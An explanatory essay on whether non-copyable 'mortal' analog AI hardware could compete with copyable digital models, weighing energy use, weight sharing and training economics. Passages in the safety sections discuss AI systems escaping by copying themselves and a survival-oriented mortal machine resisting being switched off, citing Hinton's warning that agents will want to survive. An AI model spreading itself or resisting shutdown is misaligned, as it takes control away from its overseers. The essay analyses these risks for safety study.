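# Could non-copyable AI hardware compete with copyable digital AI?

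## What makes AI hardware mortal, and what competing would mean

Mortal hardware is a proposed class of computing device for artificial intelligence in which learned knowledge works only on the machine that learned it, so the knowledge is lost when the machine fails. Today's AI models, by contrast, are files of numbers, and a company can load the same file onto thousands of machines at once. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, coined the term "mortal computation" in 2022 for the non-copyable approach, which he thought could use far less energy. Another argument for it is safety, since AI that cannot multiply might be easier to control. Whether anyone would build such machines while rivals keep building copyable ones depends partly on physics and partly on competition.

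### Weights and copies

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has an adjustable strength, usually called a weight (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). During training, the network processes an example, and an algorithm measures the error in the output and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples. Training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model, called inference, normally doesn't change the weights.

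What the developer has paid for is therefore almost entirely in the weights. A digital machine stores each weight as a string of bits, and its circuits only have to tell two well-separated states apart, so a little electrical noise does not turn a one into a zero. Even a copy of a copy of a digital model is the same file, and making it costs almost nothing compared with training. Analog circuits work with continuous currents and voltages, so noise limits their precision. According to *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021), no two analog devices are exactly alike, and nobody can make a perfect clone of one.

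Identical copies of a model can give slightly different outputs when they run on different hardware. Computers round after each addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions, and different graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI) add in different orders. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran identical inputs and weights on three generations of Nvidia chip. With Nvidia's own routines, none of the seven test cases gave identical bits on all three. At 32-bit precision the differences were at most about five millionths of the output's scale. At the coarser 16-bit precision common in practice, rounding can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks, and the texts then diverge. When the researchers fixed the order of every addition in the network's linear layers,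 where most of the arithmetic happens, those layers matched bit for bit in all seven cases. The variation between chips is therefore mostly a by-product of tuning for speed.

Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, uses the idea of copyability to define mortal and immortal computation. A processor's instruction set is the fixed list of elementary operations it can carry out, such as adding two numbers. Manufacturers build very different chips to the same list, and a program combines operations from it. Kleiner calls a computation immortal if it is composed of reference operations like these, and mortal if it is not. Any machine that implements the list can run an immortal computation. A mortal computation has no shared reference because it relies on the peculiarities of one piece of hardware, such as unplanned variations in its wiring.

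Kleiner acknowledges that this is a negative definition, and Hinton's original description can be read in two ways. It could mean that a mortal computation is an ordinary one whose details no outside programmer fully knows, or, more strongly, that it does something conventional computation cannot do. The weaker reading is enough for questions of competition, since a buyer cares what a machine does and what it costs.

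*Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) sets a much stricter standard. It also requires a mortal computer to regulate itself so as to persist in its surroundings, somewhat as an organism does, and its examples include small robots built from frog cells. A chip in a data centre could lose its knowledge when it fails and still not meet that standard. In both accounts, the knowledge is lost when the device dies, and that alone is enough to rule out copying.

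### Analog does not mean non-copyable

"Analog" and "non-copyable" are different properties. An analog chip represents numbers by physical quantities. A common design is a grid of memristors, components that hold an electrical conductance engineers can set with voltage pulses. The inputs arrive as voltages, each memristor passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents add up along each column. The grid thus multiplies a list of inputs by a table of weights in one step, in the place where the weights are stored. Whether the learned content of one grid can move to another depends on how the weights got there, and there are three main cases.

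**Programmable analog hardware** receives its weights from a digital file. Developers train the network on ordinary computers, perhaps with a simulation of the chip, and then write the weights into the device. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) calls this in-silico training. If the chip breaks, the owner can load the same file onto another. IBM's analog chips, which have shown real energy savings, work this way.

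However, the writing is imprecise. *OpenMENA* (2025), which presents an open-source memristor board, lists interference between neighbouring memristors and variation in their range among the causes of a lasting gap between the intended and actual weights. In *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017), a network's accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell from 97% in software to about 72% once it was converted to run on an analog system.

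The usual remedy is to **tune each chip to its own flaws and keep a digital master copy**. In the 2017 experiment, further training with the analog hardware in the loop restored accuracy to 95% with only slight changes to the weights. *Edge AI without Compromise* (2021) gained about two percentage points on an image-recognition test by measuring the output of one layer of a chip and retraining the later layers to suit it. As long as the digital copy exists, the owner can load it onto another chip and repeat the tuning if necessary, so weights adjusted to one chip's defects are not mortal.

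*Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to train weights on a memristor chip and reports that they can be copied directly to other chips without retraining. The chip did the multiplications, while a digital unit kept a high-precision copy of every weight and added up the small corrections. The unit reprogrammed a memristor only when its accumulated correction passed a threshold. The chip reached 97.73% accuracy on handwritten digits. According to the researchers, the weights transfer because training on imperfect hardware made them robust to imperfections in general.

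With **in-place learning**, the physical device adjusts itself, and its state is the only complete version of the weights. In *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses*, Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues (2026) show why an engineer might want this. Backpropagation, the standard training method, carries error signals backwards through all the layers. On an analog chip, this requires running the grids in reverse with high-precision converters, and random errors in writing the weights compound from layer to layer. Dupuis and colleagues instead gave each layer its own target and changed each memory cell with a single weak pulse in the right direction, without reading the cell afterwards. They tested this rule in simulations that replayed the measured behaviour of 2,457 real devices. On photographs of house numbers, it matched backpropagation with one type of memory (82.5% against 82.2%)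 while using 6.4 pulses per device instead of 378. With a second, more erratic type, it scored 84.9% against backpropagation's 31.5%.

A chip trained by unverified pulses carries no record of its weights. Someone could measure every cell afterwards, but the readings might not work in another device. In *The Reciprocal tau-Cell*, Jin and Chaffey (2026) designed and simulated a small analog circuit that sorts iris flowers into three species. They trained the weights in software, then copied them into versions of the circuit whose transistors differed at random. At the mismatch they expected for transistors of this size, the copied weights kept 93.3% accuracy. With larger mismatch, representing smaller transistors, median accuracy fell to 86.7% and then to 76.7%, and the worst circuit's accuracy was 53%. After further training that used only error signals measured on the circuit itself, the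 four worst circuits rose to between 88% and 96%.

The test set had only 30 flowers, and the retraining started from the software weights, so this was repair rather than learning from scratch. Jin and Chaffey also did not move the repaired weights to a second circuit. I expect the weights would do badly there, given how the software weights fared, though Wu and colleagues' result is a reason for caution. The experiment suggests that mortality comes in degrees. Copied weights work with little loss on well-matched transistors, but weights become more specific to one device as the parts get smaller and less uniform.

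Only devices that learn in place are fully mortal, and they are scarce. Guo, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* that most existing physical neural networks still rely on digital computing for training. So when an analog chip shows good energy efficiency, the result usually applies to copyable AI.

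### Where the energy goes

A joule is the energy that a one-watt device uses in one second. Chip designers compare machines by joules per operation, where an operation is one elementary step such as an addition. A convenient unit is the picojoule (pJ), a trillionth of a joule. This measure leaves out how many operations a task needs. A chip that uses half the energy per operation but needs three times as many operations uses 50% more energy overall. The measure that matters commercially is the energy advantage, k, which is the energy a digital system uses divided by the energy the device uses for the same useful work.

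In digital chips, an arithmetic operation takes far less energy than fetching data from a separate memory chip. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives 1.31 picojoules (pJ) for a 32-bit operation on a 7-nanometre-generation chip, and roughly 1,300 pJ to fetch 64 bits from memory on a separate chip. Other estimates of the ratio are lower. *A Modern Primer on Processing in Memory* (2020) cites figures from about 115 to about 800, depending on the operation and the system, and the older 45-nanometre figures in *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) give a ratio of 512 for a 64-bit addition. According to *Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications* (2016), a memory cell holds only about a hundredth of a picojoule, but reading it from another chip can take 5 pJ because the signal has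 to charge the lines in between. Across whole systems, *Processing Data Where It Makes Sense* (2019) attributes 40% of the energy in scientific applications to moving data, 35% in mobile applications and 62% in consumer ones.

Language models spend a lot of energy on memory access because they read their weights from memory again for each word or word fragment they produce. By the energy figures in *Data Gravity*, one pass over the weights of a model with eight billion 16-bit weights takes about 2.6 joules for memory access and about 0.02 joules for arithmetic. Memory access takes less energy in practice, because AI servers use memory that sits closer to the processor and takes less energy to read. They also answer many requests at once, so one reading of the weights serves them all. With 32 requests together, the batch size in Cooper and colleagues' tests, the memory energy per request falls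 to about 0.08 joules. A rival design has to beat digital systems that already use these methods.

Computing inside the memory avoids most of these trips. Ororbia and Friston count this among the benefits of mortal computation, but a memristor grid avoids the same trips when its weights are loaded from a file. Any further saving from mortality has to come from tolerating imprecision, which allows cheaper parts and weak pulses that nobody verifies. The size of that saving is far less clear than the saving from moving less data.

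The brain is the standard evidence that much lower energy use is possible. It runs on about 20 watts, and if it performs 10^18 operations a second, as *Data Gravity* assumes, each operation uses about 0.00002 pJ, some 65,000 times less than the digital operation above. The exact factor is unreliable, because a synaptic event is not a 32-bit multiplication and the operation count is itself an estimate. But the 20-watt figure is reliable, and the brain can learn language and do science on that power.

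A human brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over its first twenty years. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 1,287 megawatt-hours by the figure Ororbia and Friston cite, or about as much as 370 brains use in that time. But every copy of GPT-3 starts with the result of that training, whereas each child has to learn from the beginning, which takes the same energy again.

### What would count as competing

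The safety case for mortal hardware also starts from the fact that digital models can be copied. A digital model that leaks or escapes can run on any suitable machine, and its developer cannot recall it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the public release of weights as irreversible for this reason, though it notes that there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. An AI bound to one device could not spread by copying itself or pool its experience with thousands of duplicates, and destroying the device would destroy what it had learned. People who favour the design for safety reasons hope it would keep AI systems few, slow to improve and possible to switch off.

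Whether such a system could hold its own against copyable AI comes down to three tests.

**Energy for the same useful work.** Suppose that training takes energy T and that one machine uses energy R over its working life. A digital developer with N machines trains once and uses T + NR in total. If every mortal device must learn for itself, but uses only 1/k as much energy for both learning and running, the mortal fleet uses N(T + R)/k. This is less than the digital total only if k exceeds N(T + R)/(T + NR), which approaches 1 + T/R as the fleet grows. If training takes as much energy as fifty machines use in their lifetimes, a large mortal fleet must be about 51 times as energy-efficient to break even. This comparison leaves out the price of the chips, which could favor either side. It also assumes that each device learns from scratch. Distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's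 outputs, might reduce the energy needed to teach each new device.

**Speed of improvement.** Copies of a digital model can each learn from different data, and the developer can then combine the changes to their weights. This weight sharing works because a given weight plays the same role in every copy, which is not true of devices with different physical quirks. Mortal machines would have to learn from one another's outputs instead, and their training methods also lag behind digital ones. In 2024 Momeni and colleagues described physical neural networks as "far from competitive" with digital ones and knew of no training method for them that had matched backpropagation's scale and performance. Much of the newer work has modest goals. Jin and Chaffey, for example, aim for low-power learning at the sensor, where a device could succeed without competing with a large language model.

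**Unilateral adoption.** A developer might choose mortal hardware with no assurance that rivals will do the same. If the design is cheaper and improves as fast, rivals will adopt it out of self-interest. If it falls short, the developer accepts a safety tax, meaning the capability, money or time given up for the safer option. Race pressure (the incentive to drop precautions because a rival may get ahead) makes it harder to keep accepting that loss. Rivals' models also remain copyable, so the developer could accept the whole tax without much reducing the world's exposure to copyable AI.

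## Hinton's proposal, and why he judged digital computing stronger

Engineers designed digital computers so that a person could tell them exactly what to do. Every machine therefore has to carry out the same instructions in the same way. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, a lecture abstract from late 2023, Hinton says this requires high energy use and precise manufacturing. A computer that learns from examples needs this uniformity less, because nobody writes out its steps in advance. Hinton proposes that such machines could abandon the separation of software from hardware. Each one would learn to use its own electrical properties, at very low power, but what it learned would be useless in any other machine.

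### What the trade offers

Hinton describes the gains as low energy use and ease of fabrication. In a January 2026 lecture in Hobart, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he contrasted brains, which grow cheaply, with digital chips, which need precise manufacturing in Taiwan. Cheap fabrication is probably further off than low energy use. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the user the gears to ascension (*Hinton*, 2023) expected such chips to keep using silicon, or at least standard chip components, for the time being.

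In his last couple of years at Google, which he left in 2023, Hinton looked for a way to run large language models on analog hardware at about 30 watts instead of something like a megawatt. These figures come from Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, the transcript of an April 2024 podcast interview, and are round numbers rather than measurements. Taken at face value, they imply an energy advantage of about 33,000. The large mortal fleet in the earlier example needed an advantage of about 51 to break even, so a hundredth of Hinton's figure would have been more than enough.

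The plan depends on finding a suitable learning algorithm. Backpropagation needs an accurate description of what every component does to the signal, and nobody has one for a chip whose parts all differ slightly. Hinton therefore called for an algorithm that can use the components' properties without a good model of them. His candidate was the forward-forward algorithm, which trains each layer using two forward passes and no backward pass.

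Before a device wears out, a successor has to learn from it by distillation, a kind of education that Hinton calls "slow and painful".

### Why he changed his mind

Hinton tried to get language models running on analog hardware but "never made it work," he told Sana, adding that the attempt had taught him to appreciate digital computation. He had already reached his conclusion by 25 May 2023, when he lectured in Cambridge. The abstract in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) describes the mortal design and then gives two reasons for his judgment that large-scale digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge than biological computation".

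One reason Hinton judged digital computing stronger is that copies of a digital model can share weights. According to Stellar Moments, he said in Hobart that two digital agents can share a billion bits this way, while a sentence passes roughly 100 bits from one person to another. The first figure is about ten million times the second.

That comparison is with people talking, but two mortal machines would not have to talk. A teacher device could label millions of examples for its student at electronic speed. It could also pass on the probability it assigned to every possible answer, which carries much more information than the single answer it chose. So the gap between weight sharing and teaching between machines is probably much smaller than a factor of ten million, but we can't tell how much smaller from Hinton's figures.

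Knowledge also doesn't have to decay each time one device teaches the next. Hinton told Sana about an old experiment in which he trained a network to recognise handwritten digits using examples of which half had wrong labels. The network's error rate still fell to 5% or less. Hinton compares this to a good student who ignores the half of an adviser's statements that are rubbish. A student device might become more accurate than its teacher in the same way if the teacher's mistakes were random. If a defect in the teacher's hardware kept producing the same mistake, the student would likely learn it too.

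His other reason is that backpropagation scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware. A better procedure could change this. The local rule of Dupuis and colleagues is a step in that direction, although recognising house numbers is a much smaller task than training a language model. The advantage of pooling is more durable because it comes from copyability itself. Even with a perfect learning algorithm, each mortal device would have only its own experience and whatever others could teach it.

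Hinton's judgement is therefore mainly about learning. He did not conclude that analog computing would fail to save energy. He compared digital machines with brains, and an engineered mortal device could fall between the two.

### The safety suggestion

In 2023, Hinton suggested in WIRED that analog AI would be less dangerous than digital AI because analog devices could not merge what they had learned. That autumn, the University of Toronto reported him saying that he had begun to warn about AI partly because digital intelligences can be copied and can share information.

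The safety gain and the competitive loss therefore both come from preventing devices from pooling what they learn. A developer who chose mortal hardware for this reason would give up what Hinton regards as the main source of digital AI's strength. Better engineering could reduce other drawbacks of mortal hardware, such as slow training or unreliable parts. But if it also let mortal devices pool their learning quickly, they would compete better and the argument for their safety would be weaker.

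The protection might also be incomplete. The gears to ascension accepts that an exact copy of a mortal device would not behave exactly like the original, but suggests that an engineer could scan the chip, use a second AI system to convert the scan for new hardware, and then correct the result by distillation. Nobody has shown that this works on a large device. If it did, copying would be expensive and approximate instead of impossible. That might stop an AI from spreading unaided, but not a determined company or government from copying it.

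The same post describes mortal machines as inscrutable chunks of trained matter, which is a problem for safety work. Developers can run risky tests on a duplicate of a digital model and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong, but every test of a mortal device happens on the only one that exists. The gears to ascension also worries that such hardware could exceed human intelligence per watt sooner than digital hardware would. In that case, a developer who built a mortal machine for safety would also be speeding up the advances in capability that people fear.

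Hinton's remarks about the industry give little reason to expect companies to adopt his proposal. In a June 2026 interview, he objected to large public companies' duty to maximise profits for shareholders and said that AI systems should come from deliberate design instead of economic competition, according to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*. In 2024 he told Sana that China and the United States were in a race and that neither would slow down. A company under such pressure has no obvious reason to choose hardware that learns more slowly than its rivals' models, unless the energy saving makes up for it.

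### His position in 2025 and 2026

Hinton has kept to the conclusion he reached in 2023. He reused the title of the 2023 abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* on 2 June 2025 and for a speech in Shanghai that July. In the June 2026 interview, he recalled that he had always expected AI to become smarter by working more like the brain, until he suddenly realised that digital systems "have this thing that's much better than our brains", meaning weight sharing.

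In one account, Hinton's preference for digital computing depends on energy. In *Frontiers of AI*, justunsix, an audience member at Toronto Tech Week on 25 June 2025, recorded the conclusion of his comparison as "if energy is available, digital computation is preferred". These are personal notes, so the wording may not be Hinton's. The condition does not appear in his 2023 abstracts or in his comparison of the two kinds of computing in the 2024 transcript. It is still a reasonable reading of his argument, because he credits analog computation with two advantages, and low power is the only one that matters while a device is running. If the condition holds, mortal hardware could still compete where electricity is the tightest limit.

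He also saw a possible use for analog components besides saving energy. In the Sana interview he described "fast weights", temporary changes to connection strengths that depend on what a network has just encountered. Someone who hears the word "cucumber" will be better at picking it out of loud noise five minutes later, and Hinton attributed this to temporary changes in the brain's synapses. AI developers don't use fast weights because their chips process many inputs together with one shared set of weights, and a change made for one input would interfere with the others. He expected fast weights to work eventually, once machines store weights as conductances. But a copyable analog chip could use them too, by adding the temporary changes to permanent weights loaded from a file.

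By 2026, Hinton placed his hopes for safety in other approaches. According to Stellar Moments' summary of his Hobart lecture, he proposed building AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her baby, and creating an international network of institutes to share methods for keeping AI from wanting control. In that summary, he uses mortal computation to explain why digital systems know so much more than any person, not as a safety measure.

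### The opposing case: energy and inference

Ororbia and Friston consider the same trade-off as Hinton but reach the opposite conclusion. They concede that mortal computation, which ties a program's survival to its hardware, may look "unnecessary or even foolhardy" and could make programs brittle. But they think the lower energy use and cheaper hardware are worth it, and that artificial general intelligence may require at least some mortal computation.

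Their energy argument begins with Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum on the heat a machine releases when it erases information. Erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least k_B T ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy (it is unrelated to the energy advantage k). At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, or three billionths of a picojoule.

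They combine this with the Jarzynski equality, which links the work W done on a system to the change in its free energy, ΔF. Free energy is, roughly, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. Over many repetitions of the same process, the average of exp(−W/k_B T) equals exp(−ΔF/k_B T). An average of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so the average work must be at least ΔF. Resetting a bit that was equally likely to be 0 or 1 reduces its possible states from two to one, which raises its free energy by k_B T ln 2. The reset therefore takes at least k_B T ln 2 of work on average, which is Landauer's limit, and this holds at any speed.

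The next step relies on the free energy principle, Friston's theory that anything that keeps itself in existence behaves as if it were inferring the causes of what it senses. Such a system does this by reducing a quantity called variational free energy, which measures how badly its internal model fits its observations. According to Ororbia and Friston, variational and thermodynamic free energy share the same minima, so a system that infers as well as possible also uses energy as efficiently as possible. A conventional computer only simulates this kind of inference. It also has to move numbers between memory and processor, which they say takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic. They conclude that the inference should happen in the memory itself, as it does in a brain.

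### How much the physics supports

Landauer's limit applies to every machine that erases information, including digital ones, so it doesn't favour mortal hardware. Current chips and the brain both use far more energy than the limit. A digital operation that combines two 32-bit numbers into one erases about 32 bits, for which the limit is about 0.00000009 picojoules. The 7-nanometre chip discussed earlier uses 1.31 picojoules, about 14 million times as much. At the assumed 10^18 operations a second, the brain uses about 7,000 times the limit for a single bit on each operation. These gaps show that enormous improvements are physically possible, but they don't show which kind of machine will achieve them, or whether anyone can build a mortal computer that comes near the limit.

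The equivalence between good inference and low energy use has a similar weakness. Ororbia and Friston note that it depends on describing the system's behaviour as inference. Even if that description is correct, two quantities can reach their minimum at the same point while the machine wastes a great deal of energy getting there. Variational free energy also measures information, and converting information to joules means multiplying by k_B T, the same tiny quantity that appears in Landauer's limit. A real chip uses nearly all its energy to charge wires and switch transistors, at a scale millions of times larger. Better inference could still save energy by reducing how many operations a task needs, but a digital program could benefit from that too.

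The energy used to move data is the strongest part of the argument, because it is large and engineers can measure it. If moving data takes 100 units of energy for every unit used for arithmetic, a machine that eliminated the movement would use about a hundredth as much energy. That is the best case, with one request at a time. If all the movement is of weights and 32 requests share each reading, as in the earlier example, moving data takes about three units per request, and eliminating it would cut energy use only by a factor of about four. Analog multiplication might also reduce the energy used for arithmetic, so analog chips could save more than that. Still, the example suggests that a data centre would gain far less than a factor of 100 from ending data movement.

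Mortality contributes little to the energy saving, however large it is, because a memristor grid loaded from a file avoids the same trips to memory. The gears to ascension made this objection to Hinton's version in early 2023, writing that the benefits he imagined require only computing in memory, and that algorithms he designed for mortal hardware should also work on chips that do this. A company that wants lower electricity bills could therefore buy an analog chip and still copy its models. A commenter on the same post, nicky, doubted that mortal computers would be widely used unless they cost several orders of magnitude less than conventional ones, because the ability to copy a trained model would outweigh a smaller saving.

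### Whether general intelligence needs a mortal body

Ororbia and Friston support their claim about general intelligence with the theory of embodied cognition rather than arguments about energy. The theory holds that an organism's body shapes and limits its mental activity. As evidence, they cite findings that people re-enact past experiences using the brain's systems for perception and action, even when they are neither perceiving nor acting. They add that a living thing gathers information to keep existing, and that the prospect of death directs its behaviour. On this view, a program that can run on any hardware and does not face death lacks something that intelligence may need.

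Hinton disagrees about how much a body matters. He told Sana that a system learns about space and objects more easily if it can see things and pick them up, but that a very good model could learn from language alone. Even if intelligence does require a body, a robot can have one while using weights that its maker copies into every robot of the same design. The argument from embodiment therefore doesn't show that knowledge must be lost when the machine fails. The argument from death comes closer to showing this, but Ororbia and Friston support it mainly with philosophy and analogies to living things. Testing it would require comparing mortal machines with copyable ones.

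Ororbia and Friston's version also conflicts with the safety case. They want "survival-oriented processing", in machines whose intelligence grows out of an effort to persist. Hinton regards the same drive as one of the main dangers of AI. He warned in Shanghai that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). Ororbia and Friston's mortal machine could not escape by copying itself, but it would have a strong reason to resist being switched off, because no other copy of what it had learned would exist.

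## A digital model trained once and copied many times

Mortal hardware would have to compete with frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Developers benefit from copying these models both during and after training. During training, thousands of copies each process a share of the data, so the work takes weeks or months instead of centuries. After training, every copy in use starts with everything the model learned, so the developer spends the energy for learning only once.

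### How copies learn together

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a language model learns mainly by predicting the next token. In data-parallel training, many copies of the model do this at once. Each step goes as follows:

1. Every device starts with the same weights and receives a different portion of text.
2. Each copy predicts the tokens in its portion. Backpropagation then works out how to change each weight to reduce that copy's errors.
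3. The devices exchange these proposed changes and average them.
4. Every device applies the average, which makes the copies identical again, and the next step begins with new text.

Suppose three copies propose changing one weight by +0.04, −0.01 and +0.03. The average is +0.02, so all three raise the weight by 0.02. The same averaging applies to every weight and any number of copies. When the portions are the same size, a single machine would make the same change after reading all of them itself, apart from rounding. Pooling therefore gets the result much sooner, but it doesn't extract more from the text than one machine could.

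A single device that processes 10,000 tokens a second would need about 95 years to read 30 trillion tokens. If 100,000 such devices pooled their learning perfectly, they would finish in a little over eight hours.

That speed is optimistic for a large model. *Apertus* (2025) reports training an open Swiss language model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens in about 6 million GPU-hours, or roughly 700 tokens a second per chip. At that rate, one chip would take almost 1,400 years to train on 30 trillion tokens, and 100,000 chips working together with no loss of efficiency would take five days.

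BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, originally took three days to train. *Power Lines* (2025) recounts that another team later cut this to 76 minutes by using a training method called LAMB and raising the amount of text per step from 65,000 tokens to about 4 million. Pooling 64 times as much text per step made training about 57 times faster, so the team lost little to inefficiency.

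### What limits pooling

The text that all the copies process in one step is called a batch. Adding devices saves time only if the batch can grow, because the steps must run one after another. Doubling a small batch halves the number of steps needed. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) defines the critical batch size as the largest for which this roughly holds. Beyond it, extra text in each step helps less and less, because the extra copies mostly compute the same changes as the others.

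*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses an empirical formula for this limit, 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of tokens in the training run. For 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives a batch of about 50 million tokens. The paper applies it only to runs of up to 152 billion tokens, so this estimate is a long extrapolation. For a run of BERT's size, 85 billion tokens, the formula gives about 3 million, while *Power Lines* estimates 12 million using a different fit. The LAMB team found no further speed-up when it doubled the batch to 16.8 million tokens, which agrees with the higher estimate.

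Developers are more cautious in practice. Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights on about 15 trillion tokens. According to *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models* (2024), Meta started with batches of 4 million tokens, soon moved to 8 million, and used 16 million after roughly the first fifth of the run.

With batches of 50 million tokens, the 30-trillion-token run takes 600,000 steps. To finish in eight hours, the devices would have to complete each step, including the exchange of weight changes, in a twentieth of a second. If a step took one second, the run would last a week, and adding more devices wouldn't shorten it much.

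Communication makes such short steps difficult. Even if each proposed change took up only one bit, each copy of a model with a trillion weights would have to exchange a trillion bits at every step, or 20 trillion bits a second at 20 steps a second. Developers already have to split a large model across many chips because its weights don't fit on one, and this reduces the load on each chip. But those chips then have to communicate while they calculate, as well as between steps.

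*Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that network capacity was less of a problem than expected for small models, whose training speed rose roughly in line with the number of machines up to 128. Memory became the problem as the models grew. A model with 120 million weights could process 184 samples at a time, but one with 350 million could process only 20. Training larger models would have required splitting them.

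Scarce data also make pooling less useful. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that smaller batches work better when a developer runs out of new text and trains on the same text repeatedly. With a model of 1.5 billion weights and only a billion tokens of text, fewer GPUs with a smaller batch could reach a lower error than more GPUs with a larger batch, even when training time is limited.

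These limits reduce the digital developer's advantage without removing it. A run that takes three months instead of eight hours is still hundreds of times faster than one device working for 95 years.

### How much information the copies share

Hinton usually explains the advantage of pooling in bits. In a podcast interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average their changes, up from the billion he mentioned in Hobart. That is ten billion times the 100 bits in a sentence. Talking to the podcaster Steven Bartlett in 2025, he called digital systems "billions of times better than us at sharing information", according to the transcript on The Singju Post. In his abstract for a University of Bristol lecture the same year, the figure is "millions of times",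 so the exact ratio is unreliable.

Most of the trillion bits exchanged are not new knowledge, though. In the example above, each of the 100,000 devices processes about 500 tokens per step. If the model's vocabulary contains about 130,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so each device processes at most 8,500 bits of text. Any other device with the same weights could compute the same proposed change from that text, so the change contains at most 8,500 bits that are new to the other devices, or about 85 sentences by Hinton's measure. All 100,000 devices together contribute at most 850 million new bits per step, less than a thousandth of the trillion exchanged.

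Sending the text itself would take far less bandwidth. Digital devices send weight changes instead because a copy that receives them doesn't have to process the text again. Mortal devices could exchange text just as easily, but each would have to do all the learning from it.

A critic in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews objects that Hinton gives the public a false picture of how chatbots learn. Hinton has compared digital copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns. But a chatbot's weights normally stay the same while people use it, and most learning happens when the developer prepares a new version. A chatbot may seem to learn during a conversation because the system stores earlier messages and feeds them back in with the next question. The critic adds that learning during use would require filtering out jokes, errors and malicious inputs, and that distributing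 the results between data centres would overload the network.

Copies in use today do not instantly pool what they learn from millions of conversations, so a comparison that assumes they do overstates what mortal hardware would lose. But the developer still gets most of the benefit, because pooling during training is enough to produce the weights that every copy will use. Hinton's claim that chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person depends on pooling during training.

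Two of the article's other objections are weaker. The first is the question of what happens if training on one server's data would raise a weight and training on another's would lower it. This happens all the time during training, and averaging deals with it, as in the example of the three copies. The question is harder for copies that have learned separately for a long time, because their changes start from different weights. The second objection is that copies on different hardware don't calculate exactly the same thing. That is true, but the differences Cooper and colleagues measured between chips were tiny, and training tolerates much larger errors.

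### The returns from training once

Copying becomes more valuable as a developer grows. In *Train once, deploy many*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that copying gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the resources more than doubles the output. Developers commonly use tens of thousands of GPUs to train a frontier model, but each running copy needs only a few dozen.

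The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that running twice as many copies of a model produces twice as much output. The second is that developers can trade training against running. A better-trained model might solve a problem at the first attempt, for example, while a less trained one has to try many times and pick the best answer. If ten times as much training saves a factor of 10^c in running, the two assumptions together imply that

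output ∝ running computation × (training computation)^c.

Erdil and Besiroglu put c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At c = 1, a developer who doubles both kinds of computation gets four times the output, because there are twice as many copies and each is twice as productive.

The trade usually works over only a few factors of ten, and at some point more training stops improving performance on a given task. The calculation also assumes that prices stay the same as output grows. Increasing returns could therefore stop after some number of doublings.

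The same model can be used to estimate how large an energy advantage mortal hardware would need to make up for the loss of copying. Suppose a fleet of N mortal devices uses as much energy as a digital fleet and divides it between learning and running in the same way. If mortal hardware does k times as much computation per unit of energy, the fleet has k times as much computation for each purpose, but its learning is spread over N devices that can't share the results. With c = 1, its output is k²/N times that of the digital fleet, so k would have to be about 316 to match 100,000 digital copies. Each mortal device would then have received only 0.3% as much training as the digital model and would have to compensate with extra running. That is close to the limit of how far running can substitute for training, and some tasks may be impossible for a device with so little training, however long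 it runs.

Doubling the mortal fleet's energy use by building twice as many devices would only double its output, because the new devices wouldn't make the old ones any better trained.

A digital developer can also start training a new model from an older model's weights, a head start that a mortal device's replacement would not have. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the Swiss developers continued training from the weights of their earlier models. The training runs they logged took about 1.1 gigawatt-hours (GWh), compared with about 5 GWh for the original training. Specialised versions can take even less energy. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that a base model with 32 billion weights took about 1.5 GWh to train. Turning it into a model that reasons at length before it answers added 6.5% to the energy used, and turning it into an ordinary assistant added 0.4%.

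### How long the energy saving takes to repay

The extra energy needed when a model can't be copied depends on how long each machine remains in use. Suppose training a digital model takes energy T, N copies share the result, and each copy draws power r while it runs. After h seconds of use, each copy accounts for T/N + rh of energy.

A mortal device that does the same work with 1/k of the energy, but has to learn everything for itself, accounts for T/k + rh/k. The two are equal when

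h = T(1/k − 1/N) / (r(1 − 1/k)).

The numerator is the extra energy the mortal device spends on learning, and the denominator is the energy it saves per second of use. If k is at least as large as N, the mortal device is ahead from the start.

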